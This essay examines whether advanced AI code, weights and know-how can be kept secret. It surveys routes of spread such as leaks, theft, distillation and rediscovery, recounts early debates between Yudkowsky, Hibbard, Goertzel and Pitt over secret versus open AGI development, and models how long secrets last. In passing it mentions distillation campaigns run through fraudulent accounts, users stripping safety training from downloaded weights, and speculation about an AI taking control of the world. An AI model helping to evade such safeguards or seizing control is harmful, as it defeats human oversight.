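# Can the Spread of Advanced AI Code Be Delayed or Contained? Secrecy, Team Size and Openness in AI Development

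## What an AI project can keep secret and how it gets out

Information containment in AI development means that a project tries to keep its code, trained models and know-how from reaching outsiders. This differs from confining a running AI system so that it cannot act on the outside world. The opposite of information containment is diffusion, the spread of an AI capability by any route from those who first have it to others.

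The question of secrecy matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. Since the mid-2000s, people who hope to build AGI, or fear that others will, have disagreed over whether a small team should build it in secret or a large community should build it in public. Some worry that dangerous code will reach careless or hostile people, while others worry that a single company will control AGI and decide its values. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, judged complete secrecy and complete openness equally unattractive, and pointed out that a project can decide separately whether to share each kind of information it holds.

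### Five things that can spread

Present-day AI systems are trained by a program that feeds a very large body of text, images or other data through a network. The program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good. Outsiders can obtain source code, weights, algorithmic insights, data or practical know-how, and these differ greatly in size and in how outsiders can use them.

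The source code is the text of the programs that prepare the data, run the training and operate the finished model. It is usually small enough to fit on a laptop, and anyone who can read it can copy it in minutes. It is hard to guard because many employees need it every day. According to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could also read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's disorder may once have deterred some attackers, but an AI agent can now search through it. OpenAI replies that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. An outsider who obtains the training code must still find the data and pay for the training to get a working model.

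The weights are the numbers that the network has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model with a modest amount of code and enough computing power. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, at hundreds of millions of dollars. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that a competitor who obtained the weights could serve the model at negligible marginal cost. The owner also can't easily recall the weights. Ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

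An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train a system, and it may fit in a few sentences. For example, "Let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, and reward the attempts that end in a correct answer" conveys the core of a method behind current reasoning models. An outsider can copy an insight just by hearing it, but still needs code, data, chips and people to use it. Each new insight also reduces the resources needed. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At those rates, a training run that takes 10,000 processors today would take between about 170 and 3,300 a year later. The range is too wide for a precise forecast, but even the lower estimate is a fast decline.

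Data is the bulkiest item. Ten trillion tokens (fragments of words, about four characters each) fill about 40 terabytes. Much of the raw text is on the public web, so a project mainly hides its data recipe: which sources it used, how it filtered and mixed them, and which examples it had people or other models write. Developers who release their weights tend to keep the recipe secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a full data recipe.

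Practical know-how is the skill of making all this work, and it can't simply be copied as a file. Krakovna gives the example of a researcher who struggles to reproduce a neural network's results from the published paper because the settings need tuning and the machines differ. Some know-how can be written down. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that Meta published the training logbook of its language model OPT in 2022. Only staff know the rest, so an outsider has to hire them or learn by trial and error.

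### From a program to a terabyte of weights

When the debate began in the mid-2000s, participants imagined AGI as a clever program. They assumed that whoever had the source code had the AGI, and that one person could copy it and run it on their own machine. Krakovna's 2016 essay keeps much of this picture. Her examples of technical information include papers, data and source code, but not trained weights. She warned that anyone with enough computing power could run released AGI code, and that it might copy itself all over the Internet.

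The leading models of 2026 do not fit on a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which anyone can download. At half a byte each, a common compressed format, they take up about 1.4 terabytes. The model uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the operator has to keep them all in fast memory. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold about a fortieth of them. Mistral Large 4, a French model, has about one trillion weights, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that every example in the developer's documentation runs on eight graphics processors.

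Such machines are expensive to buy, but an outsider can rent them. GMI Cloud, which rents out processors, advertises one suitable type, the H200, at $2.60 an hour, so eight cost about $21 an hour. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. The old picture is therefore still roughly right for an outsider who obtains the weights, with a rented server in place of the desktop computer, but it is out of date for one who obtains only code or ideas and would still have to train the model.

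### The routes out

Publication and deliberate release are the routes a project controls completely. Researchers publish their methods for recognition and so that others can check the results, and Barnett notes that frontier companies continue to publish work on spreading a training run over distant sites. Release means putting the model's weights online. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that Mistral did so on 29 October 2026, after three weeks of extra training. Release can serve commercial ends or, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleges of China, a state's strategy of making other countries dependent on its models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded measures against the spread of AI by technical readiness. They gave limits on open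 release the top grade. They gave security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets, listed separately, the middle grade, for measures that still need significant effort.

An insider leak happens when someone with legitimate access passes material on. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Vetting, logging and narrower access reduce this risk, but a project cannot eliminate it while people still need the material to do their jobs.

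Outsiders have so far reached AI companies' internal conversations and code. In 2023 a hacker took details of GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal message channels, The Indian Express reports, and in July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' accounts and reached OpenAI's main code repository. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. But a successful thief has little reason to announce the theft, and the defences are weaker than this record suggests. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, which relays Financial Times reporting, puts both companies at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to the most capable states. Selling access to a model makes its weights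 harder to protect, because the provider must keep copies on many machines, some of them rented.

Staff who change employer take know-how and insights with them even if they take no files. Contracts and long notice periods can slow the spread of this knowledge, but engineers will still remember which approaches worked.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. It requires only the other model's answers, not a break-in, and developers use it legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies drew more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A later Anthropic report, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*,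 attributes more than 23 million to Moonshot AI alone between May and July. Both figures come from Anthropic, which is an interested party. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI support the accusation and extend it to six companies, but China rejects it. A project can close this route by serving no customers, but one that sells answers can only make distillation slower and more expensive, because rivals also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains.

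Independent rediscovery is the only route that doesn't require anything to leave the project. Other researchers work on the same problems with similar tools and arrive at the same idea, sometimes helped by just knowing that somebody has succeeded. Keeping methods secret can deprive them of hints, but it can't stop them from finding the idea themselves. Barnett and his co-authors list ways to interfere, such as tracking key researchers and banning lines of research, but only governments have those powers.

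An AI project's secrets can also get out through a combination of routes. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of output from Claude Fable 5, a closed model. If they are right, Kimi K3, which anybody can download, gained some of Claude Fable 5's abilities even though Claude Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic.

### Containment, delay, prevention and lag

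People on both sides of the secrecy debate often use these words interchangeably. Let *t*₀ be the date a project first has some capability, and *t*₁ the date the first outsider has an adequate equivalent.

- Lag is the time between the two dates: *L* = *t*₁ − *t*₀.
- Delay is the part of the lag that secrecy causes: *D* = *L*(secret) − *L*(open), where *L*(open) is the lag that would have followed if the project had published everything.
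- Prevention means that *t*₁ never comes, or at least does not come before some stated date.
- Containment means that the project's own code, weights and know-how stay inside it. It describes the information and leaves open what outsiders achieve by themselves.

Suppose a laboratory keeps everything secret and a rival reaches the same capability alone after fourteen months. The rival would have needed one month with the laboratory's weights and papers. Containment is perfect because nothing leaks, but prevention fails because the rival still gets the capability. The lag is fourteen months, and the delay caused by secrecy is thirteen.

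An observer can measure a lag if both dates are known, but estimating a delay always requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The lags of some months that analysts find between closed and open models are therefore not enough to establish how much secrecy achieved. Lags also differ among outsiders, since a well-funded state may need far less time than a small firm. Arguments about how long a secret can last usually replace the single date *t*₁ with the acquisition rate *λ*, the chance per unit of time that an outsider obtains an equivalent.

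### Who may see the work and who may change it

"Open" and "closed" cover two separate questions: who may see a project's work, and who may change the version that the project itself builds and releases.

| Case | Who may see the work | Who may change the project's version |
|---|---|---|
| Secret laboratory | Members only | Members only |
| Hosted model (Claude, GPT) | Members; customers see only the answers | Members only |
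| Open-weight model from a closed team (Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4) | Anyone sees the weights; members alone see all the data and the training process | Members only, though anyone may alter a downloaded copy |
| Volunteer open-source project (BLOOM) | Anyone sees code, data and weights | Anyone may offer a change; the maintainers accept or refuse it |

A hosted model and an open-weight model may come from equally closed teams, but they differ greatly in how their capabilities spread. The operator of a hosted model can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. Developers lose that control once users download the weights, and users can also remove the safety training, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

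Lambert defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and open source as weights plus the training data and code, so that others can replicate, modify or study the model. With only the weights, outsiders can use and adapt a model but cannot rebuild it. Some models fall in between. The chip maker NVIDIA, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million, and Lambert does not count such terms as open source. Everyday usage is looser, and CBS News describes Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

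A project can make everything public and still have few contributors. The research institute Ai2 releases the weights, data and code for its OLMo models, but an institute can do that and still let only its own staff decide what goes into the next version. BLOOM, which Lambert describes as a community-driven training run, also opened its development to outside contributors. Projects rarely let many people change a system that only a few may see, because contributors who cannot read the code have little to add.

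## How early AGI researchers argued over secrecy and open source

The dispute over secrecy started on e-mail lists. SL4 was a list for people who expected AI to overtake human intelligence, and its members often copied their messages to a second list about AGI. In 2001 they were already discussing an open-source "seed AI", a program that starts with modest abilities but can rewrite its own code, with each rewrite making it better at the next. In theory, anyone who copied a working seed AI would need little else, because the program would do the remaining research itself.

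Many early AGI researchers wanted what Eliezer Yudkowsky had named Friendly AI, advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, but they disagreed over whether publishing code would make it more or less likely. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In June 2006 members of SL4 were discussing a draft book chapter in which Yudkowsky criticised a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that developers first train simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this skill into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional value, so that the machines would want people to be happy. Yudkowsky objected that a network can pass every test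 and still have learned the wrong thing. A network that tells smiling faces from frowning ones might also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face, and a superintelligent machine that valued whatever the network accepted might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

On the list, Yudkowsky (2006) said that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his. Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky relied on specific examples and had not demonstrated a general problem. Yudkowsky thought his criticism of Hibbard was fair because Hibbard's proposal used the same general training methods, and because anyone can claim that some other, unspecified algorithm would avoid the problem.

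Both sides of the secrecy debate can cite this episode. Hibbard's design was public, so a critic could point out a possible flaw before anyone built it. But if Yudkowsky was right, a competent, well-meaning researcher had proposed something catastrophic, and such a person would be dangerous with working AGI code.

### Yudkowsky's case for a few careful people

Yudkowsky (2008) published the finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. His argument starts from takeoff speed, how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. He thought a sudden jump was likely, because an AI that improves its own code also improves its ability to make the next improvement.

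His analogy is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists piled up uranium and graphite at a steady pace, and the pile could not sustain a chain reaction until they added the 57th layer. From then on each fission could cause slightly more than one further fission on average. Yudkowsky compares an AI in which each self-improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements with one in which each triggers 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of

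1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

improvements, and then the process dies out. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit, and the process continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of hardware. A tiny difference in what the researchers build can therefore make an enormous difference to what follows.

The calculation shows how a threshold would work, but it can't show that AI has one. It also counts every improvement equally, regardless of its value. If each improvement were worth one per cent less than those in the round before, the total gain would stay finite even at 1.0006, because 1.0006 × 0.99 is less than 1.

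If a sharp jump does happen, the outcome may depend almost entirely on the first AI to make it, which Yudkowsky called a first-mover effect. One project would then have to get Friendly AI right once, on the first try, before anyone else built AI to a lower standard. He called this a local strategy, since a single group can carry it out. A majoritarian strategy needs most developers to cooperate, and he thought it could work only if no single defector could cause a global catastrophe. Where that condition holds, he viewed openness quite favourably, because researchers would learn from each other's successes and the law could require them to report publicly how they make their AIs Friendly. His disagreement with advocates of openness therefore depends heavily on takeoff speed.

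He also thought very few people could do the work. Friendly AI draws on decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and more, and no university course combined them. Outstanding performance in any field takes about ten years of effort, so people would have to start training years before the world needed them. Money could not shorten this training, and a Manhattan Project would only add noise. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars for Friendly AI, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant, and the result would be a mess of false solutions.

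Yudkowsky dated this verdict to 2006 and did not welcome it. He wanted much more funding, given as multi-year grants to young scientists who had become interested on their own. He shows that sudden money attracts insincere applicants, but this does not mean that more well-trained people would add nothing. The essay *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* makes a related objection from history. Einstein's 1905 equation was only a starting point for the atomic bomb, though popular accounts credit him with the bomb itself. Physicists had to do much more basic science before anyone could conceive of the Manhattan Project, which then took over 100,000 people.

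A small team can still publish everything it does, so the case for secrecy needs a further premise. Yudkowsky wrote that computers were already everywhere, so missing knowledge was the only barrier to dangerous AI. His nightmare was a stock of powerful, publicly available techniques that could produce AI but not Friendly AI. On these premises, each published insight lowers the barrier for everyone, including people who have done no work on safety. The hardware premise is weaker now, because the cost of training is a second barrier for an outsider who has only the ideas.

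### Hibbard's case for open source

Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008) argues that the people who design and fund AI are agents for all of humanity. Like politicians acting for voters or managers acting for shareholders, they may put their own interests first. Their decisions will affect everyone, although neither the law nor public opinion treats them as representatives. Hibbard expects even those who accept the role to feel an intense temptation to abuse it, because the stakes are so high. Transparency is the usual protection against corrupt agents, and he thinks that for AI it has to include an open-source design. He was worried about a small group using AI to rule everyone else as well as about AI turning on humanity.

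Hibbard's argument for transparency does not require publishing the code. Shareholders also rely on auditors, who see a company's books and keep them confidential. Inspectors with complete access to an AI project could likewise check on its builders without making the code public. To justify open source, Hibbard needs to explain why inspectors would not be enough.

Hibbard's second argument was that a few inspectors would miss too much. Yudkowsky had hoped for a mathematical proof that an AI would stay friendly as it changed itself. The AI researcher Shane Legg argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove something about the AI's intentions. Hibbard replied that an AI's intentions exist in physical machinery, so a guarantee about them is also a guarantee about the physical world. If no such guarantee is possible,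 he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof is possible, mathematicians often make mistakes that others find after publication, and a large community could also check that the actual program meets the conditions of the proof. All this assumes that qualified people will read the code once they are allowed to.

Hibbard admitted that malicious or incompetent people could use published code to build harmful AI. He answered that good and competent people would have to build better AI first and use it to stop the bad ones. He thought they would have time because progress would be gradual up to human level. The public would get to know voice assistants and household robots, and a serious political debate would follow. Even after AI reached human level, years or decades might pass before its intelligence increased explosively, because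 a mind has to learn from experience of the world. He also believed that democratic governments had more resources than any other institution and would win a race that started from an open design.

He also rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, where he accepted that secrecy had arguably helped. Those weapons can only kill and destroy, he argued, and the elites who control them have good reasons not to use them, because doing so would wreck productive capacity and lose them their legitimacy. But an elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and more powerful, and could also use it to prevent others from developing AI, which is much harder to do with a bomb.

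These are good reasons to distrust the people who hold the secret, but they do not address the other purpose of keeping weapon designs secret, which is to stop outsiders from copying them. The point that AI can block rival AI supports Yudkowsky's case as much as Hibbard's, since blocking rivals is one way the first project could win everything.

Hibbard's practical evidence came from releasing Vis5D, a system for displaying data in three dimensions, as open source in 1989. None of his fears came true, and users were more generous and helpful than those of a proprietary system in his department. He called this evidence anecdotal. A visualisation program also offers malicious users few ways to do harm.

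### Whether one project could pull ahead

Later in 2008 Yudkowsky debated takeoff with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in which "foom" means a very fast rise in an AI's intelligence. Hanson expected AI to develop more like an economy, in which many projects trade and copy each other's parts and knowledge. He thought a project that shut itself off would probably lose more by missing out on others' work than it gained by guarding its own. Yudkowsky doubted that one AI could make much use of content from another with a different design. He expected that a single project could pull ahead using mainly its own resources.

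In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions from the same year, Yudkowsky held that a well-designed mind would need so little data that local sources could be enough. The data would come at first from a small pool of programmer-teachers and later from a huge pool of electronic data. On this view, a closed project gives up little by refusing to share.

Developments since then favour Hanson on the narrower question of whether AI systems can learn from each other. Developers build on published weights and train models on the answers of rival models, with or without permission. This does not settle what would happen once an AI could do most of its own research, which was the scenario Yudkowsky was arguing about.

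The discussion below the list also covered how long a project would need to stay hidden. One comment pointed out that a foom might take two years, and that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply to Hanson in *What I Think, If Not Why* was that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". A project that expects a fast takeoff can accept that every secret gets out eventually, because it needs to keep its own only until the takeoff is over. If takeoff is slow, it would have to keep its secret for decades.

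### EURISKO and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute's caution about publication shows most clearly in a discussion of EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. Its predecessor, AM, had started from set theory and rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers. EURISKO could also learn new heuristics, or rules of thumb, to guide its own searches. It reportedly produced good designs for computer chips and won a national competition in the wargame Traveller two years running. Lenat wrote papers about EURISKO but kept the source code to himself.

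In December 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) was trying to get a copy of the code. He told a mailing list that he had e-mailed Lenat and received no reply, and he asked another member for the address of a friend who might have the code.

Ten years later he had changed his mind about the program. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a programmer proposed rebuilding it as open source, writing that nobody had confirmed Lenat's results and that they might be an illusion. A commenter, whom the surrounding replies identify as Yudkowsky, answered that this approach led only to AGI and not to Friendly AI. He was glad that the source was unpublished and thought that a new version would not help humanity. He explained that a Friendly AI has to change itself precisely, which takes a precise theory of intelligence, whereas EURISKO combined whatever worked. He did not think EURISKO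 was powerful enough to be dangerous, but he saw it as a first step in a dangerous direction. In another comment in the thread, apparently also his, he wrote that he avoided discussing dangerous approaches until someone he could influence began to advocate one, because others might use his warning as instructions.

Several readers disagreed. One dismissed the idea as security by obscurity, the programmer's term for a system that is safe only as long as nobody knows how it works. This reader later added that secrecy would make it more likely that a rogue outsmarted mainstream researchers, so it was better to keep the good side as well informed as the bad. Another thought the fear of AI was more dangerous than AI, because humanity would need much smarter software to survive on a planet with dwindling resources and frightened researchers might never write it. A third cited a 2005 paper as the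 state of the art. In it, a learning program controlled a simulated monkey in a playroom five squares wide.

EURISKO's source code has since surfaced. In November 2023, White_Flame described in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* how they found it by searching the web for file names mentioned in Lenat's thesis. The files were in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files, and were password-protected until Lenat died. The code is now on GitHub, and another enthusiast has run it almost unchanged.

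One man, Lenat, kept a famous AI program out of circulation for about forty years, far longer than the two years Yudkowsky thought a project might need. This was easy because few people searched for the code and no competitor needed it, and by 2023 it was mainly of historical interest. We can infer little from this case about a large project whose rivals badly want what it has. The secrecy also hurt science, because for four decades other researchers could not check whether the program worked as Lenat said.

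Although the institute kept some of its work secret, it sponsored the open-source AGI project OpenCog under Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who became its director of research in 2007. Hibbard found the institute's overall position puzzling. Its leader wanted strict limits on how people build AI but had expressed contempt for politics, and Hibbard could not see who except governments would enforce the limits. He wondered whether the institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react.

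In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained the institute's mission by saying that civilisation was not handling the friendliness of AI, so MIRI should "just go do it". Yet his next task was to describe the open problems of Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. This fits a policy of selective secrecy, under which researchers publish work on making AI safe and hold back work that mainly helps people build AI at all. The two are hard to tell apart. If Friendly AI requires a precise theory of intelligence, as Yudkowsky believed, that theory would also help people who do not care about safety.

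### Goertzel and Pitt on elites and forks

Goertzel did not accept the institute's main premise. In his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he reconstructed it as the claim that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably have a hard (very fast) takeoff, and that this would probably end badly for humanity. He complained that he had found no clear logical argument for the claim and had to put one together himself.

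Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) compared open and closed development in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They were building OpenCog, so they had a stake in the answer, but they described their preference for openness as an intuition and also set out the arguments against it.

Their first reason was distrust of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even if the members are saints. They also doubted that a closed group could protect its work. Outsiders might take it by force, someone might subvert the leadership, or a member might defect for power or money or after an internal quarrel. They wrote that this had happened many times in history, and that no group should give much weight to its own confidence that it was safe. Finally, they expected a closed team to get less criticism. They cited Linus's law, the programmers' maxim that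 with enough people looking, every bug is easy for somebody.

Goertzel and Pitt weighed this against the risk of a malicious fork, in which terrorists might copy the code of an open AGI project and develop a separate, destructive version. They observed that a great deal of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists make little use of it. People who join terrorist groups usually can't turn cutting-edge research into working systems. But Goertzel and Pitt could not estimate how much protection this gives, and they conceded that neither secrecy nor openness is a panacea.

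The protection also looks weaker for a finished program than for a nuclear physics textbook, because the textbook leaves nearly all the engineering to the reader, while a copy of a working AGI includes it. There is a similar problem with one of their nine recommendations, that developers make sure the early stages of self-improvement go slowly, with a lot of human involvement. The maintainers of an open project can do this for their own version, but they can't make anyone who forks it do the same.

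### Their case against bans

A government ban might stop independent rediscovery, which secrecy cannot. Goertzel and Pitt considered separately whether a ban could work before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI is possible before long.

After such a Sputnik moment, they argued, the benefits of AGI would be too plain for every country to give up, so some would ban it and others would press ahead. Treaties take years to negotiate even for threats as clear as nuclear weapons, and the technology would be moving fast in the meantime. A secret AGI programme would also be much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. A widely violated ban could be worse than none, because it would slow development somewhat but shift it to rogue nations, which might care less about ethics. The one exception they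 allowed was a stall in progress after the Sputnik moment, which might give governments time to set up something like the treaties on nuclear weapons.

Before a Sputnik moment, a ban on AGI would fail because nobody could define what it covered. AGI grows out of ordinary AI, and a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for progress towards it. Goertzel and Pitt asked how an official would stop a hedge-fund programmer from replacing an approved formula with a better learning algorithm. They also found it hard to imagine the United States forcing search engines back to their 1997 standard. Any country that did slow down would encourage others to speed up.

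The claim about detection has changed most. In 2012 AGI might have come from a few programmers with ordinary computers, and no inspector could have found them. A frontier training run now uses a large data centre full of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. This helps only while training needs that much hardware, and the amount needed to reach any given level of capability falls every year.

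Goertzel and Pitt expect a closed group to lose control of its work, yet they think a country could hide an AGI programme from its competitors. These views are compatible, because one defector can take code without exposing the programme to the world. But anyone who thinks that insiders regularly defect should also expect some of them to report an illegal project.

### The facts in dispute

By 2016 the argument had reached government. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's collection of notes, lists "Transparency in Artificial Intelligence", his response to a White House request for information on AI. The two sides wanted much the same outcome, and most of their disagreement was about three matters of fact.

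Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, determines whether a lead of months matters. If takeoff is fast, the first project's design may determine the outcome, and publication may help a careless developer get there first. If it takes decades, developers and governments have time to find mistakes and respond to misuse, and even Yudkowsky thought that cooperation among most developers could then work.

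Yudkowsky and Hibbard also disagreed about how many people could contribute. Yudkowsky thought very few could make AI Friendly, so a large pool of contributors would add little. Hibbard expected to find useful critics among anyone who cared to study the design. But a shortage of capable people is a weak reason for secrecy by itself, because if hardly anyone can build AGI, hardly anyone can misuse a paper about it. Goertzel and Pitt made this point about terrorists. The case for secrecy also depends on building some AGI being much easier than building a Friendly one, so that publication helps far more careless people than careful ones. Yudkowsky believed this, while Hibbard thought that good and competent people could stay ahead.

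The advantage a closed team hopes for depends on how well it can keep secrets. Yudkowsky needed a secret to last through a fast takeoff and thought it feasible to keep one for two years, while Goertzel and Pitt expected insiders or outsiders to end any closed group's secrecy. Neither side estimated how often secrecy fails or how long that takes.

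## The argument that secrecy delays but cannot prevent spread

Goertzel and Pitt expected any closed group to lose control of its work sooner or later. Their examples of theft and betrayal make this likely for a given group but do not show that it must happen. A more general argument tries to show exactly that, and it has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall a copy. An outsider who has the weights, the code or the idea keeps it.
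2. Several independent routes lead outsiders to the same capability.
3. Each route has some chance of success every year.
4. No project can close all the routes.

If all four hold, outsiders will eventually have advanced AI code too, and secrecy affects only when. The argument doesn't establish how long that will take, and a wait of two years has very different consequences from a wait of two hundred.

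### The arithmetic of several routes

Suppose route *j* succeeds at a constant rate *λⱼ* per year. The chance that it has not yet succeeded after *t* years is then e^(−*λⱼt*). If the routes are independent, the chance that none of them has succeeded is the product of these terms:

e^(−*λ*₁*t*) × e^(−*λ*₂*t*) × … = e^(−(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)*t*)

The wait for the first success therefore follows an exponential distribution with rate Σ*λⱼ* and mean 1/Σ*λⱼ*. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses this formula in a model of when developers should release an AI system. The model adds releases by foreign or competing developers to the routes out of a project.

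Suppose, to illustrate the formula, that rediscovery has a rate of 0.5 a year, leaks 0.2, theft 0.2 and hiring 0.1. (A rate of 0.5 means a 39 per cent chance of success within a year, because 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39.) The project can leave the last three routes as they are, halve their rates, or close them.

| Leaks, theft and hiring | Total rate | Mean wait | Chance that no outsider has it after 1 year | After 3 years |
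|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 1.0 | 1 year | 37% | 5% |
| Halved | 0.75 | 1.33 years | 47% | 11% |
| Closed | 0.5 | 2 years | 61% | 22% |

Even perfect security can't raise the mean wait above two years, because guarding the project's files doesn't stop other people from rediscovering the ideas. Halving the three rates that security can reduce adds four months to the mean wait, a third of the twelve months gained by eliminating them.

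The ceiling on the delay depends entirely on how easy rediscovery is. If the rediscovery rate were 0.05 instead of 0.5, closing the other three routes would raise the mean wait from 1.8 years to 20. Someone who thinks secrecy achieves little must therefore believe either that rediscovery is fairly easy or that projects cannot keep their staff and files secure.

### When rates change or depend on each other

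Real rediscovery rates vary over time, so the chance that no outsider has succeeded depends on the total rate accumulated so far. Outsiders are certain to succeed eventually only if that total grows without limit. Suppose the rate starts at 0.5 per year and falls smoothly by half every year. The accumulated total never exceeds about 0.72, so there is a 49 per cent chance that nobody ever rediscovers the secret. A chance of success every year therefore does not guarantee rediscovery if that chance shrinks too fast. EURISKO's source code stayed hidden for about forty years partly because few people were looking for it.

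For a capability that rivals badly want, the rate at which outsiders succeed is more likely to rise as computing gets cheaper and more people work on the problem. If the rate starts at 0.5 per year and doubles every year, outsiders have an even chance of success in just under a year, compared with 1.4 years if the rate stays constant.

The routes may also depend on each other. Commey's model excludes common shocks, meaning events that affect several routes or several outsiders at once. But a careless project is likely to be careless about leaks, theft and hiring together, and outside observers may not know which kind of project they are looking at. Suppose there is an even chance that the total rate is 0.1 or 1.9. The average is still 1.0, but the chance that the secret survives three years is now

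½ × e^(−0.3) + ½ × e^(−5.7) ≈ 37 per cent,

compared with 5 per cent in the table. Uncertainty about how well a project is run makes a long-lived secret much more likely than the average rate suggests.

Other kinds of dependence favour the outsider. An engineer who changes employer can tell the new one which approach worked, which speeds up rediscovery. Commey also lets outsiders choose how hard they try, and they try harder for a more valuable capability, which raises the rate. By the same reasoning, a thief who finds one route closed may try harder on another.

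Finally, a route may have several steps. An outsider who hears an idea still has to train a model with it. If each of two steps takes a year on average, the mean is two years, but the chance of finishing both within three months is under 3 per cent. The simple constant-rate formula with the same mean gives 12 per cent, so it overstates the chance of very early spread when outsiders have much work left to do.

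### How well the premises fit AI

The first premise is the safest. Weights for Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes the ecosystem of derivative models that followed. Withdrawing the original would not have removed them. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that if only a small group has a copy, the authorities might still stop it from spreading further, but they would find it extremely difficult to check that nobody had made another. The premise does not apply to a hosted model, because its customers never hold a copy.

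There is also good evidence that capabilities spread by several routes. Abiri argues that falling costs, open publication, security breaches and staff who change jobs together erode leads within months. In one recent case, a capability seems to have spread without any secret leaking. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. On 30 April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for a second developer's model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that this model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack from start to finish in two of ten attempts. The institute suggested that such skill may be a by-product of general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy.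 If so, a rival could develop the restricted capability without aiming for it.

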